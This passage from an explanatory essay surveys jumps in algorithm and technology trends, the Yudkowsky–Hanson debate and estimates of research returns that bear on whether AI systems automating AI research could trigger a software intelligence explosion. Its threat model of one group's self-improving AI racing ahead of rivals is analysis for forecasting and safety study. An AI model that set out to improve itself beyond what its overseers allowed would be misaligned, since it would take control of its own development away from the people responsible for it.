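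The survey does show how often steps of any size occur. In the 1970s, researchers improved the growth rate of 34 percent of the families known by then, or about a 4 percent chance per year for each family. The share was lower in later decades. This count includes small improvements, such as a change from n^2.9 to n^2.8, that might not matter in practice.

Growth-rate formulas can differ from practice partly because they ignore constant factors. Sherry and Thompson checked this by working out the number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of the families, and the gains were nearly the same as those from the formulas. Ignoring constant factors therefore rarely misleads, although the check may miss the worst cases. For example, the matrix multiplication algorithms with the best growth rates have such large constants that nobody seems to use them.

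The other difference is that the formulas describe the worst case, which users may never meet. In linear programming, for example, Leonid Khachiyan published the first method guaranteed to need work that grows only as a power of the problem's size in 1979. By the formulas, this is the kind of step that puts a family in the top 14 percent. But Bixby reports that people quickly stopped using it for practical computation, and *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) adds that no implementation has performed satisfactorily despite serious attempts. The practical gains came from barrier methods and from better versions of the simplex method, though every simplex version in common use still has an exponential worst case.

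The survey also excludes approximate methods and gains from running the same work in parallel, so a new solver for graphics processors (GPUs) would count as an improvement only if it reduced the total work.

### Discontinuities in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for jumps in technologies of all kinds, from bridges to superconductors. It collected about ninety candidates from readers, friends, a public bounty and searches for abrupt-looking graphs. It examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, chosen based on where it could find data.

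AI Impacts found at least one discontinuity of more than ten years in 20 of the 38 trends, and at least one of more than a hundred years in 15. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, because one event can affect several trends. The researchers called a discontinuity "robust" if they judged that it departed clearly from a well-established trend, and only 20 of the 88 were robust. Ten events produced robust discontinuities of more than a hundred years, including the first nuclear weapons, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

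The share of 15 in 38 is only a loose upper bound for similar trends, because the researchers looked for abrupt trends. For some trends they covered only part of the history, so they may have missed discontinuities in the rest. Grace expected many small errors in the data, but would have been surprised if corrections changed more than three of the ten events on the list.

The average trend had about 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year, and these accounted for about 14 percent of its total progress. AI Impacts also gives a rate of about 0.0002 a year across all the years of all the trends, which is lower partly because some trends go back thousands of years with poor data. The thresholds are too different to compare either rate with the 0.06 jumps a year in software. An integer programming solver would have to become about 10^28 times faster in one release to get a hundred years ahead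 of trend.

The number of discontinuities depends on the growth curve one expects. The cargo capacity of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven discontinuities of more than ten years between 1637 and 1876 relative to linear or exponential growth, but none relative to a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date.

The choice of measure matters just as much. For short messages, the first transatlantic telegraph of 1858 was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend in speed. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Measuring only the delivery time of long documents would therefore show no jump.

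Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, against 0.7 for other trends. This is likely because builders can push one feature very far by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun of 1918 sent shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record AI Impacts knew of was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and its barrel needed frequent replacement. Specialist solvers that language models tune for a single family of SAT formulas are a similar case in software.

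### Where the jumps came from

In the algorithm series, the largest theoretical gains come from new growth rates, such as SOR's 43,700-fold gain on the Poisson equation. In practice, a new growth rate produces a jump only if researchers already work on problems much larger than the size at which the new method overtakes the old one. Cluster methods for spin models saved no time on a lattice with 50 sites a side, but made a simulation with 1,000 sites a side 10 to 165 times faster. Factoring teams switched methods close to the size at which the two took equally long, so the switch caused no jump.

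Some jumps come when a program finally uses old theory. Bixby's chart of integer programming speed-ups, which *The Mathematics of László Lovász* reprints, labels the tallest bar "Mining Theoretical Backlog". The software version behind that bar included a new implementation of cutting planes that Gomory had described about forty years earlier. In other cases the delay was much shorter. Chaff came five years after GRASP introduced clause learning, and Gidney's 2025 estimate used ideas that were one or two years old.

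People can, in principle, spot a backlog of unused ideas in advance. Anyone in 1997 could have read the papers on cutting planes and seen that commercial solvers weren't using these methods. Predicting the size of the gain would have been much harder, since version 6.5 combined many ideas and no one had tested them together on that scale.

Methods that were too slow can become worthwhile on new hardware. Bixby describes one of the first commercial integer programming solvers, which ran on an IBM 7094 with only tape storage and so had to follow each branch to the bottom before trying another. Around 1970, a new generation of computers let programmers try ideas that had been unworkable, including better ways of choosing the next branch. GPUs have done something similar for first-order methods in linear programming.

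AI Impacts found the same pattern in the first non-stop transatlantic flight. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for 16 years, but they couldn't set the speed record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles. When they reached that range in 1919, the average speed of the fastest crossing rose about fourfold. Grace thinks an observer who followed both trends could have predicted a jump of this kind.

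Methods also arrive from other fields. The barrier methods for linear programming had roots in earlier work by Fiacco and McCormick on problems with curved constraints, but researchers noticed the connection only after Karmarkar's 1984 paper. That paper also revived interest in the simplex method, which specialists had considered finished, and so indirectly led to improvements in it. The linear programming solvers for GPUs draw on image processing. *cuPDLPx* cites a 2011 paper by Antonin Chambolle and Thomas Pock that presented a method of the type these solvers use, with applications to imaging. The solvers' gains depended on both the imported method and the new chips.

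Jumps of this last kind are the hardest to predict from a field's own series of best results, because the series leaves out any method that still trails the best one, however quickly it is improving. Neural networks had been getting better at weather forecasting for several years before 2023, but they entered the series only when they overtook the physics models, so their first appearance looked like a jump.

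## What these series suggest about sudden progress in AI

Grace compiled her survey because of the argument that if AI systems learn to do AI research, they can improve their own software and so get better at the research. The statistician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that this loop would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

AI progress could become sudden in two ways. One group could make a single jump that puts it years ahead of its rivals, or ordinary improvements could arrive faster and faster because each one speeds up the search for the next. Counts of past jumps help estimate the chance of a single large jump. Whether ordinary improvements would accelerate depends on how much research each further improvement takes.

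Grace suggested, as a crude forecast, that if algorithms reliably take between half a year and five years to become twice as good, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. She added that past rates are a weak guide, because machine researchers could be more productive than people and would probably attract much more investment.

### Yudkowsky: returns on reinvested thinking

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at MIRI, which published Grace's survey. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) argues that the key quantity is the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning the additional thinking a mind gains by using its thinking to build faster computers or better algorithms for itself.

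A simple calculation supports his argument. For decades, human engineers doubled the speed of computers about every two years, while their brains got no faster. Suppose the engineers ran on the computers they designed, and each doubling took as much thinking as the last. The first doubling would take two years, the next one year and the one after that six months, so the computers' speed would grow without limit within four years. Later doublings probably take more thinking, but each would still come faster than the last as long as the thinking required grew by less than a factor of two each time.

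Yudkowsky therefore objects to forecasts that extend old trends past the arrival of machine minds. The blog post *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) reprints his account of asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart of Moore's law. On the chart, a $1,000 computer first matched a human brain and later became a billion times as powerful, with no change in the trend.

Yudkowsky also uses evidence from evolution. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection enlarges them only if the benefit of the additional tissue outweighs the energy it uses. The brains of human ancestors kept growing for a long time, and he infers that the returns on brain size were rising, presumably because better wiring made each addition more useful. If he is right, better algorithms make additional hardware more useful. The rerun of SAT solvers on old and new computers showed the same interaction.

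### Hanson: many small gains

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, and he and Yudkowsky debated the question in a series of blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. Hanson argues from economic history, in which most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, each useful in a limited setting. He expects AI systems to become capable in the same way, by accumulating thousands of tools and pieces of knowledge. Any one group would make only a small share of these and would have to buy or copy the rest. Hanson accepts that machine minds could make the world economy grow much faster, but he expects many groups to share in the growth.

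The history of integer programming supports both men's views. Most of the published ideas behind the jump in CPLEX 6.5 gave small gains of the kind Hanson describes, but one company combined them in a single release. An AI system that could read a whole field's literature and program all the unused ideas might produce such jumps in many fields at once.

Leads in these series were usually short. BerkMin overtook Chaff within two years, and Gurobi's first release matched CPLEX 11.0. But in both cases the rivals worked at the same human speed. If one group had AI systems that could do two years of research in a month, rivals might not catch up in time.

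### Why algorithms and hardware kept pace

After seeing a draft of Grace's survey, Hanson was puzzled that algorithms and computer chips had improved at about the same remarkable speed. Huge companies with tightly coordinated research make the chips, while small groups of specialists who watch and copy each other make most algorithms. He suspected that the similar rates had a common cause.

He considered four explanations and thought that faster hardware fitted best. Many ideas for better algorithms may be available at any time, but researchers can test only as many as their computers allow. He later added that some methods were already known and became worthwhile only when machines could handle larger problems. The explanations lead to different predictions for a world in which AI systems supply much more research labour while the amount of hardware stays fixed:

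| Explanation | Why algorithms kept pace | More labour, same hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Digital technology | formal reasoning helps both fields | algorithms keep improving |
| Programming tools | both fields use better software | improvement speeds up as the tools improve |
| Algorithms drive hardware | better algorithms make new chips possible | algorithms keep improving |
| Hardware allows more tests | researchers can try more ideas | improvement slows as researchers wait for machines |
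| Hardware suits new methods | methods with high overhead start to pay off | improvement slows once the suitable methods are in use |
| Growing research effort | both fields added researchers at similar rates | improvement speeds up if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly |

The last explanation isn't on Hanson's list, but it follows from the economic model in the next part of this section.

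Hanson doubted the other three explanations on his list. Many digital technologies improve slowly, he had seen little sign that programming tools mattered so much in either field, and he had never heard anyone explain chip progress by algorithms. He concluded that self-improving algorithms were less likely to make huge gains, and that governments would do better to fund hardware research than algorithm research.

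His preferred explanation can also be tested against later events. Individual processor cores were no longer speeding up as they once had, while the number of cores kept growing, so he expected algorithms for parallel machines to keep improving and algorithms for single cores to improve more slowly. Linear programming fits this prediction well, since its standard methods stalled after 2004 and the rapid recent gains came on graphics processors. SAT solving fits less well, because solvers limited to a single core kept improving.

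The coincidence between algorithmic and hardware progress may also be smaller than it looks. In Sherry and Thompson's survey, the median family of algorithms improved more slowly than hardware except on enormous problems. The two improved at similar rates mainly in the series that people chose to record.

### When improvement feeds on itself

Economists have a formula for how much research each improvement takes. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply one that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy:

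proportional improvement per year = θ × I^λ / A^β

A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much it achieves with a given amount of computing. I is the research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.

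The returns parameter r is λ divided by β. If research effort grows by a steady percentage each year, efficiency eventually grows steadily too, r times as fast. With r = 2, efficiency doubles every three years if research effort doubles every six.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the software's efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run, so I grows in proportion to A. The formula then reduces to a constant times A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If r is below 1, progress slows down, and if r is exactly 1, it continues at a steady percentage rate.

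*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so two copies can then run on the same computer. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the second and third take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings occur in the model within eight months. Real software must approach some physical limit, so r has to fall eventually, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

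Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done in the field doubles. The two definitions agree when λ is 1. Their definition implies that each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. If the first doubling took a month, software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year, and progress would keep slowing after that. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last.

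### Estimates from SAT, linear programming and chess

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. The "simple ratio" is the yearly improvement in efficiency divided by the yearly growth in research effort. The estimates in the next column come from a statistical model that allows for random variation. The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Software | Efficiency doubled every | Simple ratio | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
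|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Chess (Stockfish), 2013–2024 | about 1.5 years | 2.4 | 0.8 | standard error 0.15 |
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Learning from fewer trials, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |

The SAT estimate looks the most favourable to an intelligence explosion, but it isn't based on measured speeds. The Time Leap Challenge counted solved formulas and concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues took that conclusion, assumed that hardware doubles in speed every two years, and gave SAT solvers the same rate. Grace's measurements of repeated competition formulas give a doubling time of about 3.3 years. With that figure, the simple ratio falls from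 4.2 to about 2.5, which is still above 1.

The estimate for linear programming comes from the ninefold gain that Koch and colleagues measured. They also found a fiftyfold gain for integer programming, or a doubling every 3.5 years. If research effort grew equally fast in both, the simple ratio would be about 2.7 for integer programming, compared with 1.5 for linear programming. The range for linear programming is also too wide to support a forecast. At the low end, each doubling would take more than eight times as long as the one before, and at the high end about five-eighths as long.

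Research effort is even harder to measure than efficiency. For SAT and linear programming, Erdil and colleagues estimated it by counting the people who had published papers on the subject, using the database OpenAlex. They acknowledge that their results depend on this choice and that they lacked the data to compare alternatives. Such a count can easily miss the work of company teams, which made much of the progress in linear programming. For the US economy as a whole, Erdil and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the number of researchers and productivity.

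The SAT and linear programming estimates each rest on a single observation, the average rate over about two decades. The starting assumption was deliberately vague, with a 90 percent range for r from 0.03 to 37.5, and the observation narrowed that range a great deal. But one observation isn't enough to test whether the formula fits the field.

The data for chess are much better. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of the open-source program Stockfish. They converted its rating into efficiency, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling. They measured effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, a network of computers that compares versions of the program. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. The simple ratio of these growth rates is nearly three times the full model's estimate of r, which was only about 0.8. That estimate is little more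 than one standard error below 1, so the data don't show whether r is above or below 1.

The number of tests depends on how many computers take part, so this r mainly measures the return on more testing. It is more relevant to Hanson's explanation than to what more researchers could achieve with the same machines.

Stockfish's efficiency also jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network that evaluates positions. Erdil and colleagues used a model that allows for jumps, but the histories it simulated rarely contained one that large. When they checked the model's predictions on the last fifth of the data, they deliberately included the jump in the data used to fit it. Without it, the fitted model would have shown almost no tendency to jump. Someone who had studied only Stockfish's record up to 2019 could likewise have wrongly concluded that it had almost no tendency to jump.

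### From old series to AI research

Eth and Davidson give the SAT and linear programming estimates little weight because these solvers don't usually rely on neural networks trained on large amounts of data. They consider image recognition, with an r of 1.4, a better guide. For algorithms in general, they divide the median improvement of 28 percent a year in Sherry and Thompson's survey by growth of about 7 percent a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of about 4, which they advise treating with great caution.

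The 28 percent applies to problems with a billion items. For a million items, the median improvement is 15 percent, which gives an r of about 2. For a thousand, it is 6 percent, which gives an r of about 0.9. The choice of problem size alone can therefore determine whether r is above or below 1.

Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate of r to between about 1 and 4 because AI systems also improve through new abilities and through techniques applied after training. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because rapidly growing computing power helped past progress but would not help an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. At r = 0.5 each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and at r = 2 about 71 percent as long. They put the chance of an explosion under these conditions at 30 to 60 percent. These adjustments are mostly judgement, so the older series have little influence on the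 result.

The adjustment for hardware matters most because it corresponds to Hanson's explanation. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let experiments use less computing power, so a fixed stock of machines can run more of them. AI researchers could also plan experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of its language model GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

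These replies are weaker if researchers have mostly been finding the easy improvements that each new scale of computing makes possible. Eth and Davidson themselves raise this possibility. The Poisson equation illustrates it. Better methods brought far larger gains on large grids than on small ones, so a researcher whose computer could handle only a small grid would not have seen the larger gains.

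Training time could also slow the loop, since a leading AI system can take months to train. In Eth and Davidson's model, this delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it if each training run is shorter than the last. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each later run takes 75 percent as long, they fit into eight months. But shorter runs use up some of the efficiency gains that could otherwise make the systems more capable.

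Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software in more detail. It relies heavily on the same 2024 estimates of r, so the two analyses are not independent evidence that r is above 1.

### Objections to the comparison

Critics can object that SAT solving and linear programming are narrow, mature problems with small research communities, while AI is young and employs far more people. In principle, r accounts for community size because it compares progress with research effort, but the estimate depends on whom one counts. For chess, Erdil and colleagues note that one could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrower group usually starts smaller and grows much faster, which lowers the simple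 ratio.

The old series could also be too pessimistic, if their fields were mature and the easy improvements had already run out. But a field's age can be a poor guide to how much improvement remains, as the progress in linear programming after the mid-1980s shows.

Another objection is that the sample is biased, because people measured these problems partly for their fast progress. Grace replies that such a sample still shows what fast progress looks like, and that a pattern found across very different problems probably holds for others too. This reply works better for average speed than for jumps, because jumps vary so much from one series to another.

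The most serious objection is that a faster SAT solver still does the same job, whereas AI systems also gain new abilities. Eth and Davidson agree that new abilities explain most of AI's growing economic importance. They extend r to cover new abilities by counting one as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. This makes the theory consistent, but the extended definition is hard to apply to data on past research because humans did that research.

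Smooth progress in efficiency can also produce abilities that appear suddenly. Many individual SAT formulas became solvable in a single jump, while the total number solved rose more evenly. A smooth average is therefore little reassurance about an especially important ability, such as doing research without help.

### Efficiency in training AI

Measurements of algorithmic progress in AI itself avoid some of these objections. They track how much less computing it takes to train a system to a fixed level of performance. The table compares them with the older series.

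| Task | Period | Efficiency doubled every |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 2001–2020 | 6.3 years |
| Integer programs, CPLEX | 1991–2007 | 13 months |
| Training image recognition | 2012–2022 | 9 to 16 months |
| Training language models | 2012–2023 | 8 months (range 5 to 14) |
| Training translation systems | short periods before 2020 | 4 to 6 months |

Hernandez and Brown found that the computing needed to train an image-recognition system to match one from 2012 fell 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. Epoch AI, the research group behind Erdil and colleagues' paper, estimated that it halved every 9 months. Eth and Davidson guess that AI software as a whole doubles in efficiency faster, about every six months, partly because the training figures leave out improvements made after training.

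Language models therefore improved faster than even integer programming, by a factor of about 2.8 a year compared with 1.9. But fast progress doesn't imply a high r. Erdil and colleagues' figures imply that the number of authors grew by nearly 90 percent a year in image recognition, compared with about 9 percent in SAT solving. Image recognition improved faster, yet its estimated r is less than half as high because research effort grew so much faster too. Human researchers alone cannot sustain that growth for long.

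The faster a field's usual progress, the larger a gain must also be to count as a jump. A tenfold cut in the computing needed equals about 21 years of progress in linear programming but only 2.2 years in training language models. To move two years ahead of trend within one year, a new training method would have to cut the computing needed about 23-fold.

Techniques applied after training sometimes come closer to producing a jump. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single innovation, such as a better way of prompting a model or giving it tools, often improved performance as much as using five times more computing in training would, and occasionally as much as using about a hundred times more. At the language-model rate, a fivefold gain equals 1.5 years of progress and a hundredfold gain about 4.4 years, which would be a jump if it came within a year. But these gains applied only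 to particular tasks, so average performance over many tasks could rise smoothly even if such gains were common.
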